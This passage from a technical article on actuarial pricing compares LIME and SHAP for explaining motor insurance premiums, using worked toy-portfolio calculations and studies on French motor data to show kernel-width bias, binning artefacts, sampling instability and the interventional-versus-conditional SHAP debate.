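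| Factors in the tariff | Default width | Fitted slope | Understated by | Mean age in the weighted sample | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −1.92 | 36% | 31.6 | 84% |
| 4 | 1.50 | −0.92 | 69% | 38.5 | 38% |
| 9 | 2.25 | −0.49 | 84% | 41.5 | 13% |

The extra factors need not affect the price at all. They matter because the software widens the kernel for each factor it counts.

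When the perturbations are normally distributed, the slope LIME fits to any smooth model equals the model's average slope over the weighted sample, so "local" means "averaged over that sample". With nine factors, the sample has a mean age of 41.5 and a standard deviation of 12.8 years, compared with 14 years for the portfolio. The explanation of a 24-year-old's premium therefore describes a group of drivers, about two thirds of whom are between 29 and 54.

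A narrower kernel reduces this bias but leaves little data for fitting the simple model. At a width of 0.5, the slope is still 20% too small. For a policy with average values of all nine factors, the effective number of artificial policies (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) falls from about 4,400 to about 50. It is even lower for an unusual policy.

A better remedy is to use the package's option to draw the artificial policies around the policy being explained. The weighted mean is then x₀, and in this example the slope is correct at any width. However, the option has no effect while the bins are switched on, which is the default.

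### What the bins hide

The bins change the meaning of the coefficients. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the values that the coefficients approach as the number of artificial policies grows. If the log rate is a sum of separate effects, one per factor, their formula simplifies to

$$\beta_j=\bar f_j(\text{own bin})-\text{average of } \bar f_j \text{ over the other bins}$$

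where the bar denotes the average effect of factor j within a bin. The kernel width cancels out. For a multiplicative tariff, then, the default version of LIME compares one quarter of the portfolio with the other three quarters, and the policy matters only through the bins it falls into.

All policies in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the youngest quarter of drivers are those under 34, an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old with the same car and bonus-malus level get the same coefficient for age. In the earlier example with six drivers, the model predicted 24 claims per 100 years for one and 16 for the other.

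LIME can give opposite explanations for policies on either side of a bin edge. Suppose the GLM's log rate falls by 0.0051 per year of age, and the age bins have means of 28, 39, 49 and 65, with an edge at 44. For a driver of 43, LIME compares the bin's mean age of 39 with an average of 47.3 for the other bins and gives a coefficient of +0.042. For a driver of 45, it compares a mean age of 49 with an average of 44 and gives −0.026. Age appears to raise the price for the first driver and lower it for the second, although their log rates differ by only 0.010.

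A LIME coefficient can also be close to zero just because of the number of bins. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten inputs at a point in the middle of the data. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins per input, but all ten were close to zero with five, because the mean of the middle bin then equals the average of the other bins' means.

The kernel width matters again when factors interact. In an experiment on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that a coefficient could change sign as the width changed. Their earlier paper applied a simplified version of LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both inputs matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second input disappeared from the explanation.

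With tree models, LIME can also show an effect that doesn't apply to the policy being explained. Suppose a tariff with nine factors doubles the rate for drivers in the youngest quarter whose cars are in the most powerful quarter, and charges everyone else the same rate. A 50-year-old with a powerful car pays nothing extra for it, but the default coefficient for power is 0.17, which an underwriter would read as an 18% surcharge. The coefficient is positive because about a quarter of the artificial policies with powerful cars have young drivers. Garreau and von Luxburg call such effects artefacts and expect them to be less visible in models with many inputs.

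### Artificial policies that could not exist

LIME draws each factor separately, so the artificial policies lack the correlations in the portfolio. They include 18-year-olds with a bonus-malus level of 50, as the PD calculation does.

In the toy portfolio with the B-only tariff, this independence does no harm. For a young driver with a high bonus-malus level, LIME gives B a coefficient of log 2, which corresponds to the correct relativity of 2, and gives age (A) a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove more generally that, in the limit of many artificial policies, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to any factor the model does not use, however strongly it correlates with one the model uses.

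LIME's explanation becomes misleading when the model is wrong where data are sparse. Older drivers with a high bonus-malus level make up 5% of the portfolio but 19% of the artificial policies (0.75 × 0.25). If the model predicts 32 claims per 100 years for them instead of 16, the explanation of the young driver's premium changes, although the premium itself does not. With the default width, the relativity for B rises from 2 to 3.2, nearly as far off as the 3.4 from the PD plot, and the young driver now appears to get a 21% discount for age.

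The developers knew of the sampling problem. Their to-do list, in a copy of the repository on uithub, includes better ways to sample around a point in tabular data, such as conditional sampling.

### Different answers from repeated runs

LIME draws new artificial policies each time it runs, so two explanations of the same premium can differ. *S-LIME* (2021) demonstrates this with 100 explanations of one case from a breast cancer dataset. Each run used 1,000 artificial cases and selected the five most important inputs. The selection varied between runs, and even the order of the top three changed.

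A rough calculation shows how much this matters for a tariff. With bins, a coefficient is the difference between the average over a quarter of the artificial policies and the average over the other three quarters. If the log rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 around the fitted model, the standard error with 5,000 policies is 0.4/√(5,000 × ¼ × ¾), or 0.013. Two factors with effects of 0.05 and 0.06 will often swap ranks between runs, but an effect of 0.3 will not disappear. Ten times as many artificial policies reduce the error to 0.004, which is practical when the model is a set of trees but harder when each prediction is slow. *BayLIME* (2020), which replaces the local regression with a Bayesian one, notes that querying the model less, the obvious way to save time, makes the inconsistency worse.

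*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures for checking the stability of an explanation. The first is the average share of selected factors that two runs have in common. If each run selects seven factors and they share five, the share is 71%. The second measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same coefficient overlap between runs. Wide intervals overlap easily, so very noisy coefficients may pass as stable on this second measure.

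They applied both to boosted trees with 20 inputs, trained on Italian loan data. Ten LIME explanations of one applicant's score agreed well under one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty and poorly under another. On a version with 100 inputs, LIME gave almost all the inputs similar, low importance, because distances in so many dimensions hardly distinguish near cases from far ones.

Most fixes address the sampling, which *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies as the main source of instability. S-LIME keeps adding artificial cases until a statistical test indicates that the selection of variables is stable. The earlier DLIME avoids random draws by using only training rows, chosen by clustering and nearest neighbours. It gives the same explanation every time and uses no impossible policies, but it may fit poorly where the data are thin. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies another source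 of randomness in the step that turns a bin back into a number so that the model can make a prediction. Switching off the bins removes that step.

These repairs have not settled whether LIME's rankings are stable. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images, still measures how well the rankings from repeated runs agree. More samples also don't correct the error caused by the kernel width. In the nine-factor example, a million artificial drivers would give the slope of −0.49 very precisely, but it would still be 84% too small.

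### Whether the simple model fits

A LIME explanation is reliable only if the simple model fits well, and the fit can be poor even for the one policy being explained. For the 24-year-old in the nine-factor tariff, the fitted line predicts a log rate of 1.52 and the tariff model predicts 2.25, so the line gives less than half the model's rate. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that such an error generally remains even when the model being explained is linear, because LIME's bins discard information.

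Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. The Python package returns an R² and the simple model's prediction for the policy. But the R² is not mentioned in the documentation of the options for displaying an explanation as a list, a chart or a web page, so a reader who sees only the chart may not know that the fit explains 13% of the variation. Even a high R² should be interpreted with care, because it measures the fit to the artificial policies, many of them far from the one being explained.

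### One tree for the whole portfolio

A global surrogate is a simple model fitted to the black box's predictions for all policies at once. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022), a survey for insurers, suggests that global surrogates were probably the first approach to interpretability, since early methods extracted rules or trees from neural networks.

A decision tree of depth four is a typical choice. It applies at most four yes-or-no tests to a policy and has up to 16 leaves, so it fits on a page. An actuary can fit it to the tariff model's predictions for the actual portfolio, without generating artificial policies, and measure how much of the variance in those predictions it explains. On the B-only tariff, a single split on the bonus-malus level reproduces every price.

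A simple model fitted to a real tariff misses some of the variation in its rates. Suppose a boosted model's log rates have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a tree of depth four explains 70% of their variance. The tree's errors then have a standard deviation of 0.27. An error of one standard deviation makes the tree's rate for a policy 32% too high or 24% too low. The tree can show which broad groups the model separates, but errors this large mean it cannot explain an individual premium.

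Correlation affects the tree too. If the model uses the area code, the tree may split on the closely related population density instead. Unlike LIME, a global surrogate can therefore attribute predictions to a factor that the model ignores. Actuaries have also fitted surrogate GLMs to a black box's predictions to use the GLMs as tariffs.

### What a pricing team can use LIME for

LIME's main attraction is that its explanations can be short. With K set to three, an underwriter gets a rule with three factors for one policy, whereas SHAP gives a number for every factor. (KernelSHAP, one way of computing SHAP values, solves a regression much like LIME's but with different weights.) Visani and colleagues add that a fitted local model can answer what-if questions, such as how a score would change if an applicant earned €5,000 more, as long as the change is small. For a tariff, this requires a version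 of LIME that samples around the policy and does not bin the factors. But an actuary explaining a single policy can also change the factor and rerun the tariff model, which gives the exact answer.

LIME can also reveal that a model relies on something it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. If a tariff model relied on a policy number or another field with no plausible connection to risk, that field would stand out in the same way.

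The text example also suggests why LIME suits words better than rating factors. Deleting a word from a post gives an obvious neighbour, but nothing in a portfolio determines how far the neighbourhood of a 24-year-old driver should extend. LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* calls this choice arbitrary when there is no prior information.

There is little evidence on how often actuaries use LIME. Delcaillau and colleagues, drawing on their own research and industry experience, describe LIME and SHAP as the two main local methods in practice. They recommend LIME as a first tool despite its sensitivity to the kernel and to random sampling. In Responsible Machine Learning with Insurance Applications, Lorentzen and Mayer write that people use LIME mainly for text and images. They describe it in one paragraph and explain their own French motor model with SHAP.

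## SHAP: dividing one premium among its rating factors

A LIME explanation may not add up to the price it explains. For the 24-year-old in the nine-factor tariff, the fitted line gave less than half the model's rate. SHAP takes the difference between one policy's prediction and an average prediction, and divides all of it among the rating factors. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in 2017, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953.

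### The Shapley value

*All clear* (Gawlowski, Richard and Liew, 2022) uses a model of claim size to show why such a rule is necessary. The model predicts £30 for one policy, against an average of £20, and its three inputs have to account for the extra £10. The first input raises the prediction by £3.50 if it is added first and by £12 if it is added last. Neither figure is more correct, so Shapley's method averages the input's contribution over all six possible orders, which gives £7.25. The other two inputs get £4.25 and −£1.50, which brings the total to £10.

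In general, a game consists of a set M of p players and a function v that gives the payoff v(S) of every group S of players, or coalition. The Shapley value of player j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is the share of the p! orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three players, it is 1/3 when j comes first, 1/3 when j comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two players who can come before j when j is second.

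Shapley showed that this is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(M) − v(∅), the payoff of all players together minus the payoff of none.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Dummy player:** a player who never changes the payoff gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

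The proof of uniqueness starts with a game that pays 1 to every coalition containing all members of some set T, and nothing to the others. Players outside T are dummies and get zero, so the players in T, who are interchangeable, get 1/|T| each. Apart from a constant, any game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its values. But the theorem applies to a given v, and an actuary still has to choose which v to use for a tariff model.

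### Turning a prediction into a game

For a tariff, the players are the rating factors of one policy, and v(S) is the log rate the model predicts when it knows only the factors in S. A trained model cannot run with a blank for driver age, and a model refitted without age would be a different model. SHAP therefore needs a rule for filling in the missing factors. Interventional SHAP takes them from a background portfolio, regardless of the values of the known factors:

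$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,\,x_{i,\setminus S})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here x is the policy to explain, the policies i form the background portfolio and the weights w are their exposures. With no factors known, v is the average log rate. With one factor known, it is the height of that factor's PD plot at the policy's value, so interventional SHAP extrapolates just as PD plots do. (Conditional SHAP, the main alternative, draws the missing factors given the known ones.)

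For a GLM with numeric factors, the formula reduces to φ_j = β_j(x_j − x̄_j), where x̄_j is the portfolio mean. If the mean age is 45, the GLM's coefficient of −0.0051 gives a 20-year-old driver a SHAP value of 0.128, or a factor of 1.14. A 45-year-old has a SHAP value of 0, or a factor of 1. In the first section's coefficient table, the same 45-year-old had a factor of 0.795 because the baseline there was an age of zero.

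The toy portfolio shows what happens when factors interact. Suppose the tariff doubles the rate for a high bonus-malus level (B = 1) and multiplies it by a further 1.5 if the driver is also young (A = 1). A young driver with a high level then pays 3 times the base rate. To divide this price, one needs v for four coalitions:

| Known factors | Calculation | v | Rate relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
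| None | 0.05 log 2 + 0.20 log 3 | 0.254 | 1.29 |
| A | 0.25 log 3 | 0.275 | 1.32 |
| B | 0.75 log 2 + 0.25 log 3 | 0.795 | 2.21 |
| A and B | log 3 | 1.099 | 3 |

Youth adds 0.020 if it comes first and 0.304 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.162. The bonus-malus level adds 0.540 if it comes first and 0.824 if it comes second, which average to 0.682. Exponentiating these values gives factors of 1.18 and 1.98. Multiplying the baseline of 1.29 by both factors gives 3, apart from rounding.

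The baseline of 1.29 is a geometric mean, because SHAP averages logarithms. The ordinary average rate in this portfolio is 1.45, so an insurer that charged everyone the baseline would collect 11% less than its expected claims. Describing 1.29 to a policyholder as the average price would therefore be misleading.

The factor of 1.18 for youth does not appear in the tariff. A young driver pays the same as an older one at a low bonus-malus level and 1.5 times as much at a high one. Youth alone adds 0.020 and a high bonus-malus level alone adds 0.540, but together they add 0.844. The remaining 0.284 arises only when both are known, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each factor. The resulting SHAP values do not show the interaction, because a tariff without one, with a base rate of 0.97 and relativities of 1.24 for youth and 2.48 for a high bonus-malus level, would give this policy the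 same baseline and the same two values.

### Sampling, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Computing SHAP values exactly requires v for all 2^p coalitions, or 512 for nine factors. Each value of v is an average over the background portfolio, so explaining a single premium with 100 background policies takes about 51,000 predictions.

Permutation sampling replaces this enumeration with random draws. Each pass starts from a random background policy and changes its factors, one at a time in random order, to those of the policy being explained. A factor's draw is the change in the log rate when that factor is changed. A pass takes p + 1 predictions and yields one draw for every factor, and averaging the draws over many passes estimates the SHAP values. In the toy example, the draw for youth is log 1.5 in 40% of passes and zero in the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.199, so a standard error of 0.01 requires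 about 400 passes.

In their survey, Delcaillau and colleagues define v by a conditional expectation, but their sampling formula takes the missing factors from a random policy regardless of the known factors, so it estimates interventional SHAP.

KernelSHAP obtains all the values from one regression. As Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, set it out, the SHAP values minimise

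$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq M}\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}\Big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big]^2$$

subject to the condition that they add up to v(M) − v(∅). This is LIME's weighted regression with three changes. The simplified description of an artificial policy records which factors have the policyholder's own values, the constraint forces the fit to be exact for the policy itself, and the weights depend on the number of known factors instead of a distance. KernelSHAP gives the same weight to a coalition with one known factor as to one with a single factor missing, and much less to those in between. With nine factors, a coalition of one has 35 times the weight of a coalition of four.

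Gawlowski and colleagues explain the weights by how much can be learned from each coalition. Adding a factor to a nearly empty coalition shows its direct effect, while adding it to a nearly full one shows how it works with the other factors. In mid-sized coalitions, the two are hard to separate. The Python package therefore prioritises the smallest and largest coalitions when it cannot evaluate them all. It evaluates up to 2p + 2,048 coalitions for a model with p factors, which is 2,078 out of 32,768 when there are 15 factors. With up to eleven factors it can evaluate every coalition, so for a typical motor tariff the only randomness comes from the choice of background policies.

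Delcaillau and colleagues suggest that the link to LIME also makes shorter explanations possible. A penalty can remove factors from the regression, but the remaining coefficients are no longer Shapley values, because the theorem requires a regression without a penalty.

TreeSHAP is far faster but works only for trees. Because SHAP values are linear in the model, a boosted model's values are the sum of its trees' values. TreeSHAP computes these by going through each tree and handling all coalitions together. For the seven-factor boosted-trees model of freMTPL2 from the first section, computing SHAP values for 2,000 policies took about half a second.

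The usual version of TreeSHAP does not follow the interventional rule. When a tree splits on a known factor, the algorithm follows the policy's branch. When the factor is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportions of training data that went each way. Policies further down the tree have already passed earlier splits, so these proportions partly reflect the correlations between factors, and how much they do depends on the order of the splits. Two trees can charge every policy in the toy portfolio the same price and still get different explanations for the young driver with a high bonus-malus level:

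| Method | Baseline | Young driver | High bonus-malus level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.98 |
| Usual TreeSHAP, tree splits on B first | 1.29 | 1.05 | 2.21 |
| Usual TreeSHAP, tree splits on A first | 1.29 | 1.59 | 1.46 |

A slower version of TreeSHAP uses a background portfolio and gives the first row for both trees. In a boosted model with hundreds of trees, the effects of different split orders may partly cancel out. Richman and Wüthrich compared the methods on 1,000 French motor policies, using interventional SHAP for a neural network and the usual TreeSHAP for boosted trees fitted to the network's predictions. The results for driver age and bonus-malus level looked rather similar. The slower version is safer for explaining an individual premium, because what an insurer tells the customer could depend on whether a factor is 1.05 or 1.59.

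### A French premium in factors

The table shows how TreeSHAP divides one prediction of the seven-factor model among the factors. The driver is 18, has a new petrol car of brand B12 with power class 4, and lives in a place with about 48 inhabitants per square kilometre.

| | SHAP value | Multiplies the rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.371 | 0.093 |
| New car | +0.862 | 2.37 |
| Driver aged 18 | +0.650 | 1.92 |
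| Petrol | +0.333 | 1.39 |
| Brand B12 | +0.168 | 1.18 |
| Power class 4 | −0.133 | 0.88 |
| Region | −0.037 | 0.96 |
| Density | −0.036 | 0.96 |
| Prediction | −0.565 | 0.568 |

This breakdown looks like the GLM's table of relativities, but it is valid only for this policy. Another 18-year-old with an older car of a different brand will generally get a different factor for driver age. The factor of 2.37 for vehicle age compares a new car with the whole portfolio and includes a share of every interaction between vehicle age and the other factors, so it does not mean that the rate would fall by 58% if the car were a few years old.

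### Log scale or euros

SHAP can also divide the rate itself, or the premium. With a base rate of 8 claims per 100 years and €1,500 per claim, the toy portfolio's average premium is €174, and the young driver with a high bonus-malus level pays €360. Interventional SHAP on the premium scale attributes €48 of the €186 difference to youth and €138 to the bonus-malus level. Youth accounts for 26% of the difference in euros but 19% on the log scale, and both are correct Shapley values because each scale defines a different game.

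Richman and Wüthrich explain predictions for individual French policies on the scale of claim rates. For an 83-year-old driver, their neural network predicts 12.4 claims per 100 years, compared with an average of 7.5. Under the interventional rule, a bonus-malus level of 62 adds 4.7 and the driver's age adds 3.9, while the car's age of 19 years subtracts 3.3.

SHAP values in euros are easy to explain to a customer because they add up, and their baseline is the true average premium. But even a GLM's relativity of 1.2 becomes a different number of euros for each policy, so actuaries who want to compare SHAP values with a tariff table calculate them on the log scale and take exponentials.

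Wu (2025), in *Multiplicative SHAP Values*, looks for a way to have factors and a true average together. Building on a method called X-SHAP by Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, Wu averages the premiums for each coalition first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

$$\psi_j=\exp\Big(\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[\log \bar\mu(S\cup\{j\})-\log\bar\mu(S)\right]\Big)$$

where μ̄(S) is the average premium when the model knows the factors in S. For the toy policy this gives a baseline of 1.45, the ordinary average, with factors of 1.17 for youth and 1.76 for the bonus-malus level. They also multiply to 3.

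The better baseline rules out the fast calculation with TreeSHAP, because the logarithm of an average premium is not the sum of separate parts for frequency and severity, or for individual trees. Wu notes that a version for tree models still lacks proofs. The method keeps relativities consistent only if the tariff has no interaction, although Wu says that the relativity between young and old drivers does not change with the type of car. In the toy tariff, the ratio of the factors for young and older drivers is 1.34 at a high bonus-malus level and 1.10 at a low one.

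Wu's worked example, which explains a hypothetical home insurance premium of $726 against an average of $600, contains an error and should not serve as a template. In its table of coalitions, a security system raises the premium from $600 to $630, yet the final explanation gives an 8% discount for it. The printed coefficients do not solve the example's equations, whose exact solution gives a 5% surcharge. Wu's literature review is more useful. Of 45 applications of explanation methods in general insurance pricing published from 2020 to 2024, 52% used SHAP and 32% used LIME.

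### Exposure and the background portfolio

SHAP should be applied to the model's predicted annual rate. If it is applied to the expected number of claims over the policy's own exposure, a six-month policy carries a term of log 0.5, or −0.69, on the log scale. This term could outweigh most rating factors, although it has nothing to do with risk.

The background averages also depend on whether policies are weighted by exposure. If all drivers with a high bonus-malus level in the toy portfolio had policies for only half a year, weighting by exposure would lower the baseline from 1.29 to 1.16. TreeSHAP takes its proportions from the trained trees, and the software determines whether these are proportions of policies or of exposure.

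The choice of the background portfolio has an even larger effect, because it determines the comparison. The next table explains the same price, 3 times the base rate, in three ways:

| Background | Baseline | Young driver | High bonus-malus level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.98 |
| Young drivers only | 2.41 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| One older driver with a low level | 1.00 | 1.22 | 2.45 |

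If SHAP compares the policyholder with a background of other young drivers, being young adds nothing to the premium, and a high bonus-malus level adds little because most of the others have one too. A background of a single reference driver corresponds to the base levels of a GLM. An explanation is incomplete unless it states the background, and an insurer that updates the background each year will change its explanations even if the tariff stays the same.

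### Frequency and severity together

The log of the technical price is the sum of log frequency and log severity, so by linearity its SHAP values are the sums of theirs, provided both models use the same background portfolio and weights. If young drivers' claims are also 20% more expensive, the severity SHAP value for youth is 0.75 log 1.2, or 0.137. Adding the frequency value of 0.162 gives 0.299, which raises the factor for youth from 1.18 to 1.35.

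The frequency and severity explanations are harder to combine in euros, because multiplying them produces terms that belong to two factors at once, such as the frequency SHAP value of driver age times the severity SHAP value of brand. *mSHAP* is designed to give SHAP values for such two-part insurance models.

### Dependence plots

SHAP values for a sample of policies can also describe the whole model. A SHAP dependence plot has one point per policy, with the value of a rating factor on the horizontal axis and that factor's SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the factor has no interactions, all policies with the same factor value have the same interventional SHAP value, and the points lie on the centred PD plot. Vertical scatter means the factor's effect depends on other factors. Software usually colours the points by the factor that best explains the scatter.

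For the toy tariff, the plot for the bonus-malus level has four distinct points:

| | SHAP value at B = 0 | SHAP value at B = 1 | Difference | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drivers | −0.214 | 0.530 | 0.744 | log 2 = 0.693 |
| Young drivers | −0.265 | 0.682 | 0.947 | log 3 = 1.099 |

The PD and ALE plots both give a single step of 0.795, a relativity of 2.21 that applies to no driver. The SHAP dependence plot shows a steeper increase for young drivers, but it includes only half of the interaction, and the other half is in the plot for age. The steps for young and other drivers therefore differ by 0.203 instead of the correct log 1.5, or 0.405. Relativities calculated from these steps would be 2.58 for young drivers and 2.10 for others, instead of 3 and 2.

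The earlier example f = x₁x₂, with standard normal inputs and correlation ρ, shows how the three plots are related. The PD plot of x₁ is flat, and the ALE curve is the parabola ½ρ(x₁² − 1). The interventional SHAP value of x₁ is ½(x₁x₂ − ρ), and its average over the cases with a given x₁ is the ALE curve. With ρ = 0.8, the points in the SHAP plot at x₁ = 2 have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, whereas those at x₁ = 0 all lie at −0.4. This spread shows that the parabola is an average from which individual cases can differ, which the ALE curve alone would not show. The upward trend at high x₁ still comes from the correlation, so the middle of the cloud is not the effect of x₁ on its own.

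For the seven-factor French model, the dependence plot of vehicle age starts very high for new cars, stays close to zero from one to twelve years and then falls. The scatter is considerable, and colouring the points by brand explains much of it: brand B12 raises the predicted frequency for brand-new cars and lowers it for others. A PD plot of vehicle age would show the high start but not that it depends on the brand. (SHAP interaction values, which divide a prediction among pairs of factors, separate such effects explicitly.)

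R users can draw these plots with the shapviz package and compute KernelSHAP with the kernelshap package. Richman and Wüthrich use both packages and refer to a tutorial by Mayer, Meier and Wüthrich (2023), *SHAP for Actuaries*, for a fuller description. They also take the settings of their boosted trees from the tutorial's published code. In their plots, colouring by bonus-malus level best explains the scatter for driver age. Colouring by brand best explains the scatter for bonus-malus level, under both interventional SHAP and TreeSHAP.

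### LIME and SHAP for the same policyholder

Delcaillau and colleagues applied both methods to a 19-year-old driver from Picardie with a new B12 petrol car and a bonus-malus level of 125. Their XGBoost model, which uses all nine factors, predicts 0.94 claims a year, a higher rate than it predicts for 99% of the policies it was trained on. Their GLM predicts 0.86.

LIME ranks the bonus-malus level as the main reason for XGBoost's high prediction, followed by the car's age and the region. SHAP ranks the new car first, and fuel, brand and bonus-malus level also contribute. In both explanations, the car's age and the bonus-malus level matter a great deal and the driver's age matters little. The small effect of driver age is surprising because it is among the three most important factors in the model as a whole and its PD plot is high at age 19.

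One possible reason is that the bonus-malus level already accounts for much of what is unusual about this driver. Age nearly doubles the rate for the 18-year-old above, who has a similar car, but the model used there does not include the bonus-malus level.

The disagreement about fuel may come from an interaction, because the effect of fuel in the seven-factor model depends strongly on the age of the car. In a SHAP calculation, half the coalitions without fuel already include the age of this car, which is new, so an effect specific to new cars strongly influences the result. LIME's artificial cars are of all ages, and a wide kernel averages the effect away.

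The two methods also gave slightly different results for one policyholder under the GLM, which has no interactions. Some difference is unavoidable even then, because LIME's default version compares the policy's level of a factor with the other levels, while SHAP compares it with an average that includes the policy's own level. If half the cars run on petrol, LIME's coefficient for petrol is twice the SHAP value, but for a rare bonus-malus level the two are almost equal.

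The SHAP settings in their study add to the uncertainty. The calculation used 12 random orders and at most four reference policies, whereas LIME used 10,000 artificial policies. In the toy portfolio, four policies drawn at random would include no driver with a high bonus-malus level 32% of the time, and the baseline would then be 1 instead of 1.29. Delcaillau and colleagues report that other settings did not change the results significantly. They could have removed the doubt by using all the coalitions, since nine factors have only 512, or by using TreeSHAP, which works directly on XGBoost models.

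## What SHAP credits when rating factors are correlated

If all we know about a driver is that they are young, interventional SHAP samples their bonus-malus level from drivers of all ages, while conditional SHAP samples it from young drivers only. The two methods agree when the factors are independent, but can explain the same premium quite differently when the factors are correlated. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which explanation is right.

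### Two value functions

If f is the log rate, x the policy and S the set of known factors, the two value functions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\left[f(x_S,X_{\setminus S})\right],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\left[f(x_S,X_{\setminus S})\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

When only one factor is known, the conditional value is a point on that factor's M plot, and the interventional value is a point on its PD plot. Conditional SHAP therefore avoids the PD plot's extrapolation but mixes the effects of correlated factors.

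The toy portfolio with the B-only tariff shows the difference. The policy to explain is a young driver (A = 1) with a high bonus-malus level (B = 1), who pays twice the base rate. The table gives the average log rate relative to base for every coalition:

| Known factors | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 log 2 = 0.173 | 0.25 log 2 = 0.173 |
| A | 0.25 log 2 = 0.173 | 0.80 log 2 = 0.555 |
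| B | log 2 = 0.693 | log 2 = 0.693 |
| A and B | log 2 = 0.693 | log 2 = 0.693 |

Only the second row differs. A quarter of all drivers have a high level, but 20 of the 25 young drivers do. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

$$\phi_A^{\text{int}}=0,\quad \phi_B^{\text{int}}=0.520,\qquad \phi_A^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12(0.555-0.173)=0.191,\quad \phi_B^{\text{cond}}=0.329$$

Both pairs add up to 0.520. Converted to factors, the interventional SHAP values are 1.00 for youth and 1.68 for the bonus-malus level, while the conditional values are 1.21 and 1.39. The conditional explanation therefore includes a 21% loading for youth, although the tariff never uses age.

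The size of this loading depends on the correlation. For a linear model with two standardised factors, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional value of the first factor as

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\right)$$

If the model ignores that factor, β₁ is zero and the factor's SHAP value is ½ρβ₂x₁. In the toy portfolio the correlation is 0.73, and half of that times 0.520 is again 0.191.

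The other policies show a further side effect:

| Policy | Interventional: age | Interventional: level | Conditional: age | Conditional: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, low level | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Older, high level | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Young, low level | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| Young, high level | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.21 | 1.39 |

Under the conditional rule, a high bonus-malus level has a factor of 1.79 for older drivers and 1.39 for young ones, so the points in a dependence plot scatter vertically. With interventional SHAP, such scatter indicates an interaction. This tariff has no interactions, and the scatter comes entirely from the correlation.

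### Why an unused factor should get nothing

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional rule with a causal argument:

1. A prediction is the output of a program, and the program's inputs cause it. What causes what on the road is a separate matter.
2. To find the effect of an input, one sets it to a value by hand and leaves the other inputs alone.
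3. Setting an input by hand reveals nothing about the others, so they keep their usual joint distribution.
4. The average output under that distribution is the interventional value function.

An input the program ignores therefore gets zero. Their example is an extreme version of the B-only tariff. Two yes-or-no inputs always have the same value and the model returns the first, yet conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the second.

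Under the conditional rule, knowing that a driver is young raises the expected log rate from 0.173 to 0.555, so age contributes to a coalition even though the tariff has no term for it. Crediting age is therefore consistent with Shapley's dummy-player rule, which applies to the game v, not the model f.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then approximated it with the interventional expectation because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional expectation is the right definition, and that trying to approximate the conditional one more accurately is a mistake.

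### Why the unknown factors should depend on the known ones

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) argues that the value of a coalition S should be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the factors in S. Under squared-error loss, that estimate is the conditional expectation. Knowing that a driver is young, for example, gives some information about the driver's bonus-malus level, and the interventional rule ignores that information.

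It also evaluates the model on policies that cannot exist. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional SHAP in R and Python, argues that a model's output for such policies has little practical relevance.

The toy portfolio shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model again predicts 32 claims per 100 years instead of 16 for the five older drivers with a high level. The young driver's premium stays the same, but the explanation changes:

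| | Interventional: youth | Interventional: level | Conditional: youth | Conditional: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-only tariff | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| Rate of 32 in the sparse cell | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.11 | 1.46 |

Interventional SHAP now shows a 24% discount for youth. When only the high level is known, it gives the sparse cell a weight of 75%, the share of older drivers in the portfolio. The conditional rule gives it 20%, the share of older drivers among those with a high level. If the cell were empty, the conditional rule would give it no weight.

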